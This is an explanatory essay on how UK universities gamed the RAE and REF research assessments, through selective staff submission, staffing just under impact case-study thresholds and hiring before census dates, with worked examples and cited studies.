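# Gaming of UK research assessment: selective submission, hiring before the census date, and the comparison with AI metrics

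## What do the UK research assessments measure, and what depends on the score?

Every few years since 1986, the public bodies that fund British universities have asked panels of academics to grade the universities' research, and used the grades to share out research money. The funders called this the Research Selectivity Exercise in the 1980s and the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) from 1992 to 2008. Since 2014 it has been the Research Excellence Framework (REF), with the next round due in 2029. Universities learned to raise their grades without improving their research, mainly by leaving weaker researchers out of their submissions and hiring strong ones before the date on which the funders counted staff. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern was writing about British universities in those years when she wrote "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a well-known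 sentence that AI researchers now quote too.

Before 1986 the University Grants Committee, which passed state money to the universities, assumed that all of them did research and paid all of them for it. The committee then gave up this "equity principle" for "selectivity", in the words of the UK government's *Research Excellence Framework review evidence report*, and sent more money to the universities that did best. Budgets were tight. McNay, in *Imbalancing the academy*, a history by a professor who prepared submissions from 1992 on and sat on a sub-panel in 2001, puts the change down to the Thatcher government's search for value for money in public services. The committee had been assuming that academics spent a third of their time on research, and the early rounds served to check this. (It was wrong, according to McNay.)

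Today four funding bodies, one each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, run the exercise together.

### How a submission becomes a grade

UK research assessments grade universities subject by subject. Each university sorts its research into subject areas called units of assessment, such as history or business and management, and makes a submission to each unit it enters. REF 2029 (2025) sets out 34 units, each with a sub-panel of experts, and four main panels that supervise the sub-panels. A submission contains outputs (mostly articles and books), case studies of the research's benefits outside universities, and material on the unit's strategy, people and research environment. REF 2029 (2025) sets the number of outputs at 2.5 times a staff total called the volume measure, so a unit with the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers submits 50.

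The sub-panel grades the work on a scale from unclassified through 1* (of national standing) to 4* ("world-leading"). Together the grades form a quality profile, which shows the percentage of the work at each grade. No researcher gets a personal grade. Newspapers reduce the profile to a grade point average (GPA), the mean number of stars.

Until 2008 the panels gave each unit one overall grade, and the grades were worded so that a few outputs could change it. In 2001 the top grade, 5*, required international excellence in more than half of the work and national excellence in all the rest. McNay describes a large unit that fell from 5* to 5 because a handful of its several hundred outputs missed the national standard. The profile that replaced the single grade removed this problem and let readers see the weak work that a good average had hidden.

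The funders have changed what they grade in almost every round.

| Year | Exercise | What the panels graded | Weights: outputs / impact / environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Research Selectivity Exercise | Five outputs per subject area, with a short questionnaire | – |
| 1989 | Research Selectivity Exercise | Two outputs per member of staff | – |
| 1992 | RAE | Two "best" outputs per submitted researcher, with a list of all publications | – |
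| 1996 | RAE | Up to four outputs per submitted researcher | – |
| 2001 | RAE | As in 1996 | – |
| 2008 | RAE | Outputs, environment and signs of esteem such as prizes; first quality profiles | Each panel chose its own; no impact element |
| 2014 | REF | Outputs, impact, environment | 65 / 20 / 15 |
| 2021 | REF | Outputs, impact, environment | 60 / 25 / 15 |
| 2029 | REF | Outputs, engagement and impact, and "strategy, people and research environment" | 55 / 25 / 20 |

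The 2029 weights in the table are a compromise. An earlier plan, set out in REF 2029 (2025), gave 25 per cent to "people, culture and environment" and 50 per cent to contributions to knowledge. The science minister announced a pause in September 2025, and the funders settled on the current weights when work resumed, as the London Mathematical Society's *REF 2029 resumes with new policies and guidance updates* reported. They also removed a written statement from the knowledge element. Wonkhe's *Everything you need to know about REF 2029* points out that outputs now account for all of that element's 55 per cent, whereas the planned 50 per cent covered both outputs and the statement.

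### Money and rank

One vice-chancellor told McNay that the exercises were about "fame and fortune". The fortune is quality-related (QR) funding, a yearly grant that a university may spend as it likes. According to REF 2029 (2026), the results of the next round will guide how about £2 billion of it is distributed each year. The National Conference of University Professors' *Commitment to Scholarship and Research in Universities* noted after the 1992 round that the English funding council planned to distribute 94 per cent of about £620 million on the basis of the ratings. The money is concentrated in a few universities. In 2005 Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College and University College London took 29 per cent of England's research allocation, against 6.5 per cent of its teaching allocation. QR has been a small part of most other universities' income, and fame may well matter more to them.

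Fame means league tables, and the usual table ranks universities by GPA. The two rewards use the same profile differently. Write *p*₄ for the share of a submission's work at 4*, *p*₃ for the share at 3* and so on, and *N* for the number of researchers it covers. Then, roughly,

GPA = 4*p*₄ + 3*p*₃ + 2*p*₂ + *p*₁

QR funding is proportional to *N* × (4*p*₄ + *p*₃)

The weights in the second line are those McNay gives for 2015–16, when 4* work earned four times as much funding as 3* work and lower-rated work earned none. The actual formula also adjusts for the cost of the subject, and the four nations set their own weights. *N* appears only in the funding line.

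In a hypothetical department of 40 researchers, thirty produce work that is half 4* and half 3*, and the other ten produce only 3* work. If the department submits everyone, its GPA is 3.375 and it earns 85 units of funding. If it submits only the thirty, its GPA rises to 3.5 but its funding falls to 75 units. A department head who wants rank and a finance director who wants income should therefore disagree about submitting the other ten, even though all ten do "internationally excellent" research. If the ten produced 2* work instead, the department would earn 75 units whether or not it submitted them, and leaving them out would raise its GPA from 3.125 to 3.5, so it would have no financial or ranking reason to include them.

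Something like the first case seems to have happened after 2014. McNay reports that Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial had submitted fewer staff to protect their headline quality, and that their 2016–17 allocations per academic then fell by more than 5 per cent. Some former polytechnics, which had submitted more staff and earned better grades, more than trebled their funding. Both groups drew on the same fixed budget, so the fall at the three universities was partly due to others' success and can't all be attributed to submitting fewer staff.

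Times Higher Education ranks universities by GPA and also by "research power", which multiplies GPA by the number of staff and so accounts for size. On the 2021 results, Imperial came first for GPA and ninth for power, while Oxford came seventh for GPA and first for power. A university can choose which ranking to publish on its website.

Uncertainty about funding gave universities another reason to aim for a high rank. The funders announced the weights for each grade only after universities had submitted, and changed them every year between 2009 and 2012. A university deciding whether to enter a 2* researcher could not know how much funding that person would bring in, but it could work out fairly easily how they would affect its average score.

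### What the score stands in for

The funders want to know how good a university's research is. As a measurable proxy, they use a grade for a selection of work by the people listed on a certain day.

In the first assessment, in 1986, each department submitted its five best publications, and *Research assessment in the United Kingdom* records that people soon noticed this favoured large departments. The best five papers out of two hundred will usually be better than the best five out of thirty, even if the average paper is no better. In 1992 the funders asked for a list of everything that submitted staff had published, and academics responded by publishing more. McNay, who studied the effects of that round for the English funding council, found that editors were deluged with articles, many of them irrelevant to their journals, and that researchers were "salami slicing" one set of findings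 into several papers. There was weaker evidence that they were doing more research. From 1996 the panels looked at no more than four outputs per person, which removed most of the reward for slicing.

Up to 2014, a university could choose which of its researchers to enter, so the list of people matters. The census date, when the funders counted staff, also matters because a researcher who arrived just before it brought along work done elsewhere.

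Scores can also differ from quality when nobody is gaming the assessment. McNay recalls a 2001 sub-panel that marked a former polytechnic's unit down a grade because its activity was new, and gave an older university a higher grade than its outputs deserved because it was "well found", meaning well equipped and with an established record. McNay regrets not arguing harder against both decisions. Later rounds graded environment separately, but that grade still depended heavily on past funding, so the score partly reflects earlier scores.

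### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Economists had found stable relationships between measures of money and the rest of the economy, and governments hoped to use them to steer the economy. In the 1970s, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned that any "observed statistical regularity" tends to collapse "once pressure is placed" on it for purposes of control. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, attribute this effect at least partly to incentives, because people have a reason to report a number differently once it has consequences. Figures from before and after the change are then no longer comparable.

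Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is there to monitor. His point about distorting the process goes beyond Goodhart's. Salami slicing fits Campbell's claim well, since it made the publication count less informative and the journals worse to read.

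The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is often credited to Goodhart, but Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. Strathern credited Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability the year before and had applied Goodhart's name to the idea. The example next to the sentence is the upper-second degree, or 2.1, not the RAE. The more everyone expects students to get a 2.1, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

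The article as a whole does concern the assessments. Strathern, a social anthropologist at Cambridge, was commenting on an "audit explosion" that had put universities' teaching, research and administration under national scrutiny. Strathern granted that the comparison with financial auditing points to the value of accountability, but objected that audit brings its own expectations and techniques and "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Strathern did not treat academics as innocent victims, because universities had played a large part in creating such practices. Among other responses, the article raises the possibility of reducing the flow of information so that tacit knowledge has room to grow.

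In *Missing the target*, a letter to the Times Higher, Strathern responded to a proposed set of "useful indicators" to help the public follow universities' progress. She argued that institutions would pour resources into performing well on the indicators, and that this work would be neither teaching nor research.

This anthropologist's diagnosis is persuasive, but it includes no estimate of how far RAE grades had diverged from research quality. "Ceases to be a good measure" is also stronger than anything Goodhart wrote. A grade can lose only some of its meaning, and evidence is needed to determine how much RAE grades lost.

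### Gaming, fraud and improvement

Hood and Piotrowska note that people often use the word "gaming" but rarely define it. They define it as behaviour that influences how a number comes out, is not clearly illegal, and is mainly for the organisation's benefit rather than personal gain. They compare it to tax avoidance rather than tax evasion. Their stock example is a Soviet cartoon about a nail factory that meets a target set in tons by making one gigantic nail, which breaks no rule but isn't what anyone wanted.

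On this definition, a university commits fraud if it lists an invented article. Leaving a weak researcher off the list, where the rules allow it, is gaming, because it raises the university's score without changing its research. Giving the same researcher a lighter teaching load is improvement if it leads to a better book. Hiring is harder to classify. A university that recruits a distinguished chemist from another UK university has better chemistry afterwards, but the country has the same chemists as before. Whether that counts as improvement depends on whether the score is supposed to measure the university's research or the country's.

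Being skilled at the rules does not require trickery. Jamrozik, Weller and Heller (2004) remarked in *Research assessment* that understanding "the rules of the game" seemed to matter as much as the quality of the research.

### The case for the exercise

Most people who complained about the RAE wanted to keep it. Speakers at a 1999 discussion, summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology (1999), favoured repairing it over starting again. They thought it made universities account for public money and gave funders a way to allocate limited funds selectively. Some added that many of its faults, including growing paperwork, came from changes that vice-chancellors themselves had demanded.

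In 2006 the government announced that it would move to metrics. For the sciences, it had in mind research income, numbers of postgraduates, and counts of publications and citations. The REF that followed kept expert review. This has an advantage over a formula if the experts read the papers, because they can mark down a thin paper however many citations it has. According to McNay, panel members read between 10 and 50 per cent of outputs in the earlier rounds.

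Peer review found good work in unexpected places. In 2008, 150 of the 159 institutions had at least one unit with 5 per cent or more of its work at 4*, a much wider spread than the funding would have suggested. *RAE needs changing, but not replacing*, an earlier commentary in Times Higher Education, had already concluded from similar results that extra money might achieve almost nothing in a top-rated department and a good deal in a newcomer. A grade measures a unit's quality but not how much more it would achieve with extra funding, which a funder needs to know.

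Defenders also liked the incentives the RAE created. Prospect's *Better research* argued that without it senior academics would settle into a routine of teaching and administration, and ambitious people would leave for other careers or for the United States. It dismissed the charge that the RAE encouraged too much shallow work, because each person had to nominate only four publications.

In 2004 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found a marked improvement in universities' research performance and gave the RAE some of the credit, but concluded that the exercise had outlived its usefulness in its existing form. Grades rose, but that alone doesn't show that research improved, because the panels' instructions changed between 1992 and 1996. *The 1996 Research Assessment Exercise*, a panel member's account, describes the 1992 round as a "snapshot" in which the funders forbade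 panels to consider whether a department was improving or declining. In 1996 the funders told panels to look at a department's research culture. According to Times Higher Education's *Caveats from the great exercise* (1997), panels could then give credit for the prospect of improvement, so a department that still did grade 4 work might receive a 5.

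## How did universities raise their scores by choosing whom to submit?

The funders first let universities choose which researchers to enter in 1992, when the former polytechnics joined the exercise, because many of the polytechnics' academics had not previously done research. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Research Assessment Exercise* (2004) says this freedom let the funders direct money to "pockets of research excellence" within departments. The older universities could also use it to leave out people who published but whose work would lower the average.

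### One department, three scores

Take an invented department of 20 full-time researchers with four outputs each. Twelve of them have one 4* output and three 3* outputs, an average of 3.25. The other eight have one 3* output and three 2* outputs, an average of 2.25. Leaving aside impact and environment, the department can produce these scores:

| Score | Submit all 20 | Submit the 12 |
|---|---|---|
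| GPA | 2.85 | 3.25 |
| GPA × number submitted ("research power") | 57 | 39 |
| GPA × share of staff submitted ("research intensity") | 2.85 | 1.95 |

The research is the same in both columns, but leaving out eight people raises the GPA by 0.4. That is more than the gap of about 0.3 between the Institute of Cancer Research in first place and Nottingham in 26th in the 2014 university rankings. On either of the other two scores, the department does better by submitting everyone.

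Neither correction is perfect. Research power favours large departments. Research intensity in effect gives a zero to everyone left out, which is too low for the eight people here, who average 2.25. Someone who sees only the smaller submission can't work out the true figure of 2.85 from any of the three scores.

Leaving out the other eight also costs the department little money. At the 2015–16 funding weights, the twelve bring in 21 units, and the eight would add only 2 because most of their work is rated 2*, which earns nothing. If 2* work earned half as much as 3* work, the eight would add 5 units, and excluding them would cost the department 19 per cent of its funding instead of 9 per cent. The funders paid for 2* work after the 2008 round but later stopped, and before the 2014 round they told universities that only 3* and 4* work would count towards funding.

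Until 2001, panels gave each department a single grade, and a department could gain money by leaving staff out. Steele and Talib (2000), in *The Research Assessment Exercise*, derived a formula for the best group to submit and concluded that a partial submission was optimal if two-thirds of the staff were in a higher category than the department's current rating. Two-thirds is the break-even point when each grade brings 1.5 times as much money per head as the grade below, since ⅔ × 1.5 = 1.

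The funders expected the quality profile, introduced in 2008, to remove this incentive. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee agreed that there should no longer be a financial reason to exclude anyone, but correctly predicted that the media would reduce the profile to a single figure and so encourage exclusion anyway.

To allow for selection, readers needed to know what share of its staff each department had left out. In 2001 they could see this roughly, because each submission carried a letter, from A for at least 95 per cent of staff submitted down to F for less than 20 per cent, although league tables did not take it into account. *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (Mingers and White, 2015), a critique by two business school professors, reports that the English funding council planned to publish the proportions again in 2008 but dropped the plan after the Russell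 Group of research universities threatened legal action. Mingers and White presume that the group's members would have looked worse, but they cite no source for the episode.

### What universities did in 2014

For the 2014 round, the official statistics agency published the number of eligible staff only on the day the Times Higher rankings came out, too late for the tables to include it. Mingers and White used the figures to calculate what share of their eligible staff the business schools had entered. Aston had submitted 43 per cent, Oxford 51, Sheffield 55, Cardiff 56 and Reading 61, and all five were in the top 20 for GPA. Among whole universities, Cardiff Metropolitan came 41st on GPA after submitting only 35 people, although it does little research. It came 95th when the ranking took into account the number of staff submitted. On the same basis, the London School of Economics fell from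 3rd to 28th and Nottingham rose from 26th to 7th.

Business schools may have been unusually selective. Oxford as a whole submitted 87 per cent of its staff and Sheffield 74 per cent, according to Kelly's *Funding in English Universities and its relationship to the Research Excellence Framework*. The number of researchers submitted in education also fell sharply, from 2,806 in 1996 to 1,446 in 2014, partly because some departments stopped submitting altogether. Across all subjects, universities submitted about 52,000 people in both 2008 and 2014.

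Submitting fewer staff didn't always improve a school's ranking. Warwick Business School entered a smaller share of its staff in 2014 than in 2008 and still fell from joint fifth to twelfth. The school then claimed fifth place on its website, using a ranking based on outputs alone.

To choose well, a university had to predict how a panel would grade each output. Many ran mock exercises and set a cut-off, often an average between 2.5 and 3. Business schools relied heavily on a list of graded journals from the Association of Business Schools, treating a paper as 4* if its journal was graded 4*. The list covered only half of the journals from which business schools had submitted work in 2008. The official guidance said that no panel would use journal rankings, yet in the University and College Union's survey, *The Research Excellence Framework (REF)* (2013), 28 per cent of respondents said that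 their universities used them. So whether a researcher counted as good enough could depend on a grade predicted from the name of a journal. At one of the two professors' institutions, the researchers who worked with outside organisations produced nearly all the impact case studies, but the university left those researchers out because their papers were not in top journals.

Exclusion could affect people's careers for years. Mingers and White describe a widening split in which staff who could produce 3* and 4* papers got more time and money for research, while the rest got more teaching and sometimes a teaching-only contract. In the UCU survey, 12 per cent of respondents said that a manager or senior colleague had told them that failing to meet REF expectations was likely to lead to a teaching-focused contract. Among lecturers who knew they would not be in the submission, 22 per cent had been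 told this, and 8 per cent had been told that redundancy was likely. These figures probably overstate how common such warnings were, because the union opposed the REF and only about one in seven of the members it contacted replied. They also count warnings, some of which may never have been carried out.

Universities could reasonably defend the practice, because the rules allowed them to choose and the English funding council held that the exercise was meant to assess top-level research, not all research. During an earlier parliamentary inquiry the council had called game-playing a legitimate part of a department's research strategy, though by 2004 its chief executive accepted that it was a problem. The funders were not deceived, since they paid according to the number of people submitted and a university got nothing for those it left out. Students and others who took a GPA to describe a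 whole department were the most likely to be misled.

This defence applies only when a university leaves out its weaker work, but in 2014 many universities seem to have left out good work too.

### Case-study thresholds

In 2014, when the exercise first assessed impact, a unit that submitted fewer than 15 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff had to supply two impact case studies. A unit that submitted 15 to 24.99 had to supply three, and every further 10 FTE required one more. Impact made up 20 per cent of the grade, and most of that came from the case studies, so in a unit of 20 people one case study counted for more than one researcher's four outputs combined. If that unit had two excellent case studies and a poor third one, it could avoid submitting the third by entering only 14 people.

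Times Higher Education's *Careers at risk after case studies ‘game playing’, REF study suggests* (2015) reported that Tim Horne of Coventry University rounded down the size of all 1,911 submissions to the 2014 REF, plotted how often each number occurred, and found sharp spikes at numbers ending in four. According to Simon Kerridge, a research consultant who advised one of the REF's main panels in 2021, a quarter of the 2014 submissions were less than 1 FTE below the size at which they would have needed another case study. Submissions in that range were ten times as common as those up to 1 FTE above the threshold. The pattern did not appear in 2008, when there were no case studies.

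It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for so many submissions having 14, 24 or 34 researchers. The REF manager, Graeme Rosenberg, confirmed that he had intended the number of staff to determine the number of case studies, not the other way round. At Durham, 18 of 23 submissions were within 1 FTE of a threshold. Its pro-vice-chancellor for research replied that the university had aimed to make the best submission it could within the rules, and suggested that the funders could require universities to enter everyone if they wanted to measure research intensity.

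### What happened when universities had to submit everyone

The funders had considered that idea a decade earlier. Sir Gareth Roberts, who reviewed the exercise for them in 2003, wrote that universities raised their grades by excluding weaker researchers. But he saw "a real risk" that universities would respond to compulsory submission by doing something worse, removing research from the contracts of many academics who both taught and did research. He proposed that departments submit at least 80 per cent of their staff, but the funders didn't adopt this. A year later he was less worried, and told the Commons committee he saw no reason why universities should not submit everybody eligible to apply for research council money.

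For REF 2021, universities had to submit all staff with "significant responsibility for research", and each university set out in a code of practice how it decided who had that responsibility. The funders also changed the case-study thresholds. Units with fewer than 20 FTE needed two case studies, and larger units needed one more for each further 15 FTE, up to 110 FTE.

The bunching continued under the all-staff rule, though it should have disappeared if universities no longer chose whom to submit. Kerridge counted 81 submissions of between 19 and 19.99 FTE and only 15 of between 20 and 20.99. Submissions of between 34 and 34.99 FTE were 13 times as common as those of between 35 and 35.99. Across all the thresholds he examined, a submission was more than seven times as likely to be within 1 FTE below a threshold as within 1 FTE above it. The ratio in 2014 was ten, so the rule reduced this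 kind of gaming much less than one might have hoped.

The bunching shows that the thresholds affected the size of submissions, but it doesn't show how. A university whose history unit stood at 20.5 FTE had several ways of getting below 20:

- It could make someone redundant, let a contract lapse or leave a vacancy unfilled.
- It could take research out of someone's contract.
- It could persuade someone to work part-time.
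- It could submit a historian of politics to the politics unit instead.

A unit with 17 people could also hire up to the threshold and then stop. Kerridge fears that some people lost their research time or even their jobs. Research Professional News put his analysis to UK Research and Innovation, the parent body of the English funder. A spokesperson replied that subjects overlap, so universities had some choice about where to submit people, and that the funders had approved the codes of practice and audited decisions about who was responsible for research. Moving a historian to the politics unit on paper produces the same spike at 19 as rewriting a contract, but the move does the historian little harm, while the new contract may end a research career.

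National staff figures give limited support to Roberts's warning. The Higher Education Statistics Agency's *Higher Education Staff Statistics* shows that the share of academics on teaching-only contracts rose every year, from 26 per cent in 2015/16 to 32 per cent in 2020/21. When the share passed 32 per cent, Jo Grady, general secretary of the University and College Union, told Times Higher Education that universities often used these contracts to force staff into different roles because of "perverse incentives" in the submission rules.

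The figures fit other explanations too. They count how many people are on each kind of contract, not how many have switched, so a lecturer who loses research time looks the same as a newly hired teacher. A headline in Times Higher Education, *Teaching-only contracts* (2021), had 20,000 academics "moved on to" such terms in five years, but the number is only the net increase. (A change in coverage added 31 institutions to the data in 2019/20, but they employed only about 1,600 academics, so it can't explain much of the rise.)

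The timing is also ambiguous. Times Higher Education's *REF year saw more on teaching-only contracts* (2014) reported a rise of nearly 5,780 in staff on these contracts in the year of the previous REF deadline, when universities could leave people out without changing their contracts. Universities may already have wanted fewer eligible staff, since that made the share they submitted look larger. Research Professional News' *Surge in number of staff with no research responsibility seen in REF* reported that the proportion kept rising after the 2021 submissions, to 35 per cent in 2021–22. Roberts was probably right that some universities would rewrite contracts, but we can't tell from these totals how many people were affected. Someone with access to individual staff records could find out by checking whether contracts changed more often in units just above a threshold.

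### From choosing people to choosing outputs

In 2021, universities could still choose how many outputs to submit from each researcher. A unit submitted an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time-equivalent (FTE) researcher, with between one and five from each person, rather than up to four from each as before.

Under the 2014 rules, if the invented department submitted all 20 people, it had to submit all 80 outputs, for a GPA of 2.85. Under the 2021 rules, it had to submit only 50. It could include all twelve of its 4* outputs and 38 of its 3* outputs, and drop every 2* output, while still including at least one output from each of the 20 researchers. This raised its GPA to 3.24, almost exactly what it got in 2014 by leaving out eight people.

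The share of outputs that panels graded 4* rose from about 23 per cent in 2014 to about 36 per cent in 2021. The new rule, which cut the number of outputs from four per person to an average of 2.5, could account for a rise of roughly this size. A department that kept all its 4* work while making this cut would multiply its 4* share by 1.6, taking it from 23 per cent to about 37. This estimate is on the high side, because universities couldn't be sure which outputs would get 4*, and they now had to include people they would once have left out. Better research and more lenient marking may also have contributed, but the increase is not good evidence of either.

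Mingers and White had raised a similar doubt about the previous round, in which the average GPA was 3.01, higher than Cambridge's in 2008. They looked at citations in their own field, business and management. England's share of the world's papers in the field rose from about 8 to 10 per cent between 2000 and 2012, but the proportion of English papers that were among the most cited 1 per cent barely changed.

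For REF 2029 the funders have kept the average of 2.5 outputs and dropped the minimum of one per person. In June 2025 they also planned to drop the maximum. The Royal Historical Society warned that this risked concentrating research in the hands of a few "star performers", Times Higher Education's *REF 2029* reported. Wonkhe pointed out that a unit required to submit five outputs could take all five from one person. In December 2025 the funders brought back a limit of five. A deputy chair of the steering group called it a "recommended maximum" in Times Higher Education's *REF 2029 downgrades research culture, restores five output limit* (2025). The University of York also tells its staff, in *REF 2029 Condensed guidance*, that the limit is a recommendation.

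Even if every unit keeps to the limit, half of its researchers could supply all of its outputs. In the invented department, 14 people could provide the same 50 outputs, and the other six could be left out of the submission without changing the GPA.

The funders have responded with a "statement of representation", in which each unit explains how far its outputs reflect the range of its research. Under the REF 2029 guidance, the statement must account for any area of research the unit has left out and for anyone with more than five outputs. Wonkhe's *REF is about institutions not individuals* predicted that universities would be tempted to pick what they thought was their best work and then "work backwards" to justify it as representative.

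The temptation will probably be strong, because outputs are worth 55 per cent of the overall grade and the statement will count only indirectly. Panels will use the statement when they judge the unit's wider account of its strategy, people and environment, which is worth 8 per cent.

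## Did universities hire researchers to raise their scores, and did new rules stop it?

Universities could also raise their scores by hiring researchers. Up to 2014, a researcher's four best outputs counted for whichever university employed them on the census date, even if they had done all the work elsewhere. Academics call this "portability", and compare the hiring it encouraged to football's transfer market. There is good evidence that leading universities timed their hiring to the 2014 round. They don't seem to have done the same before the 2021 round, but it is less clear that the new rules were the reason.

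### Four outputs for one day a week

For a university to submit a researcher's work to REF 2014, the researcher needed a contract of at least 0.2 FTE, or one day a week, on the census date of 31 October 2013, according to HESA's *REF publication statement for institutions*. The university could then submit anything the person had published since the start of 2008, according to *Reach for the stars* (Gibney, 2012), a Times Higher Education investigation.

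Suppose the invented department submits only its twelve stronger researchers, whose outputs average 3.25. It then hires two professors, each working one day a week and bringing four 4* outputs. The submission grows from 48 outputs to 56 and its GPA rises to 3.36, because a part-timer's output has the same weight as anyone else's.

Funding depended on FTE, so a professor employed one day a week brought in less than a full-time colleague, but far more than a fifth as much. The two hires add only 0.4 FTE, but they also improve the quality profile that the funders apply to the other twelve researchers. At the 2015–16 weights, leaving aside impact and environment, the department's funding rises from 21 units to 25.7, compared with 29 if both hires were full-time. The part-time professors therefore bring in almost 60 per cent as much extra funding as full-time ones would, for a fifth of the salary.

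Gibney asked universities how many research staff they had hired on salaries above £40,000 in 2011 and in 2012. Recruitment rose by an average of 23 per cent across the 96 that replied. York's hires rose from 77 to 121 and Bath Spa's from 6 to 26, while University College London hired fewer in 2012 than in 2011. Birmingham was recruiting 25 fellows and wanted people who could submit three or four publications at 3* or 4*. One academic told Gibney that a London university was hiring an acquaintance for a handful of days a year just to include his publications.

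Part-time posts were not always a way to game the assessment. Royal Holloway's School of Management advertised five one-day-a-week professorships, and its head said they were permanent and part of a long-term strategy. Times Higher Education reported in a headline the following year that "twenty per cent contracts" were rising in the run-up to the REF.

Two years of figures can't show whether 2012 was unusual. Rosenberg, the REF manager, told Gibney that people had complained without evidence about excessive turnover before almost every round, and that turnover had risen only slightly in the year before the 2008 exercise.

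### Sixteen years of staff records

*Institutional ‘gaming’ involving staff turnover during recent research evaluation exercises* (Harris, Mate-Sanchez-Val and Ruiz Marín, 2024) uses HESA's records of individual academics from 2004/05 to 2019/20. It concentrates on professors in the Russell Group, where hiring and departures followed the assessment cycle most closely. It sorts professors in each year into those new to UK universities (including people from abroad and people returning from retirement), those who had moved from another UK university, those who left, and those who stayed.

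The mix of professors changes over time, so a simple count for each year could mislead. The three economists therefore used a multinomial logit model, which estimates the probability of each of four possible outcomes from the year and a professor's age, salary, hours, type of contract, subject, nationality and other characteristics. The model also allows for lasting differences between individuals that the records don't capture. The estimate for each year shows how much more likely a professor was to be, say, a new entrant than a similar professor in 2008/09.

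The last full academic years before the 2008 and 2014 census dates were 2006/07 and 2012/13.

| Change in probability | New entrants | Movers | Leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006/07 to 2008/09 (after the 2008 census date) | −0.048 | −0.007 | +0.023 |
| 2008/09 to 2012/13 (before the 2014 census date) | +0.037 | +0.007 | −0.023 |
| 2012/13 to 2014/15 (after the 2014 census date) | −0.027 | −0.007 | +0.018 |
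| 2014/15 to 2019/20 (before the 2021 census date) | −0.009 | +0.002 | −0.005 |
| *Average share of professors, whole period* | *0.024* | *0.015* | *0.052* |

Hiring and departures around 2014 changed as one would expect if universities were hiring to raise their scores. New entry rose for four years and then fell within two. Departures fell and then rose, presumably because universities kept professors until the funders had counted them. The drop in hiring fits a prediction that one head of a research institute had made to Gibney, that departments would use up their budgets and freeze posts after October 2013, leaving fewer jobs for researchers who came on the market a little later.

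The evidence that universities hired for the 2008 assessment is weaker. New entry was 0.072 above its 2008/09 level in 2004/05, 0.049 above in 2005/06 and 0.048 above in 2006/07, so it was falling before the census date, when hiring for the assessment should have made it rise. The evidence for a hiring cycle is therefore mostly the steep drop afterwards, part of which coincided with the financial crisis. Moves between universities rose slightly after 2004/05, but the records begin too late to show a full build-up.

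The effect sizes also call for some caution. A fall of 0.048 is twice the average rate of new entry, so the model's estimated rate for 2006/07 must be at least double the average. The model also adjusts for part-time hours and fixed-term contracts, which were among the ways universities hired for the census.

Harris and colleagues contradict themselves on the 2021 round, reporting no upturn in hiring before the census date in one place and a small increase in new entrants in another. Their yearly estimates support the first statement. New entry was 0.007 or 0.008 above the 2008/09 level in every year from 2015/16 to 2018/19, and 0.001 above it in 2019/20. The pandemic may have cut hiring in the last months before the census date of 31 July 2020, but it can't explain why new entry was flat in the years before. The 2016 vote to leave the European Union might partly explain that, since professors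 from the older member states were more likely than British ones to be new entrants.

A study of the Russell Group also can't show what happened elsewhere. Gibney found that recruitment had risen by 44 per cent among members of Million+, a group of newer universities. Because such universities hired fewer professors, Harris and colleagues left them out.

In the same staff records, Harris and colleagues found that only a small percentage of academics switched from a research contract to a teaching-only one, and that more switched the other way. So it is unlikely that universities forcing weaker researchers to switch explains much of the national rise in teaching-only contracts up to 2020, though this may have happened in particular departments.

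### Rank or money?

For business and management, Harris and colleagues also compared the yearly cost of a typical professor with the extra QR funding that one more full-time 4* researcher would bring. They then considered a second case, in which the newcomer's influence would also raise one colleague from 3* to 4*.

| Funding year | Extra funding, one 4* researcher | Extra funding, with one colleague improved | Cost of a new entrant | Cost of a mover |
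|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | £43,208 | £67,898 | £94,710 | £89,790 |
| 2016–17 | £43,264 | £67,290 | £132,300 | £116,550 |
| 2022–23 | £23,946 | £36,243 | £114,840 | £108,240 |

The professor costs more than the extra funding in every case. Harris and colleagues conclude that universities were hiring mainly for reputation, not purely for the money. In 2007 Eric Thomas, later president of Universities UK, similarly claimed that universities had spent more on star researchers for the 2008 round than they could recover in QR funding.

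That is probably right for a professor who stays. But the funding continued for about five years after 2014, whether or not the professor stayed. At the 2016–17 rate, one full-time 4* researcher brought in about £216,000 over five years, and a mover who stayed for a year on either side of the census date cost about £233,000. A one-year stay, or a contract for one day a week, could have made a profit. New entrants worked 54 per cent of full-time hours on average, and 23 per cent of them were on fixed-term contracts, compared with 6 per cent of the professors who stayed. So money may have been a motive for some of the short and part-time appointments, even if rank explains most of the expensive ones.

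Studies of pay also suggest that universities competed for stars. *Academic Salaries and Public Evaluation of University Research* (De Fraja, Facchini and Gathergood, 2019), summarised by Harris and colleagues, models a department that divides its budget between equipment, good professors and "superstar" professors, in a university whose income depends on the REF. The model predicts that departments with better research will have higher average pay and more unequal pay, and the data fit both predictions. In research-intensive universities, performance was less strongly linked to average pay but more strongly linked to pay inequality. Departments that did well in the REF later raised salaries and added professors faster. Competition for stars could explain these findings, but departments that simply paid people more for better work would show much the same pattern.

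### When a hire is an improvement

A professor who comes from abroad and stays adds to British research, but one who keeps a main job overseas and visits for a few days a year may add little except four outputs. Harris and colleagues counted 4,604 new entrants and 2,898 moves between UK universities, so most of the professors the Russell Group hired were new to the UK system or returning to it.

Moves within the UK mostly shifted credit from one strong university to another. About 60 per cent of the movers came from elsewhere in the Russell Group, and another 30 per cent from other older universities. Some of these moves may still have improved the research. Graham Reed took a silicon photonics group from Surrey to Southampton in 2012, partly for its facilities, including a £120 million laboratory complex. Manchester spent £4.1 million refurbishing its chemistry building when it recruited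 David Leigh and a team of nearly 30 from Edinburgh.

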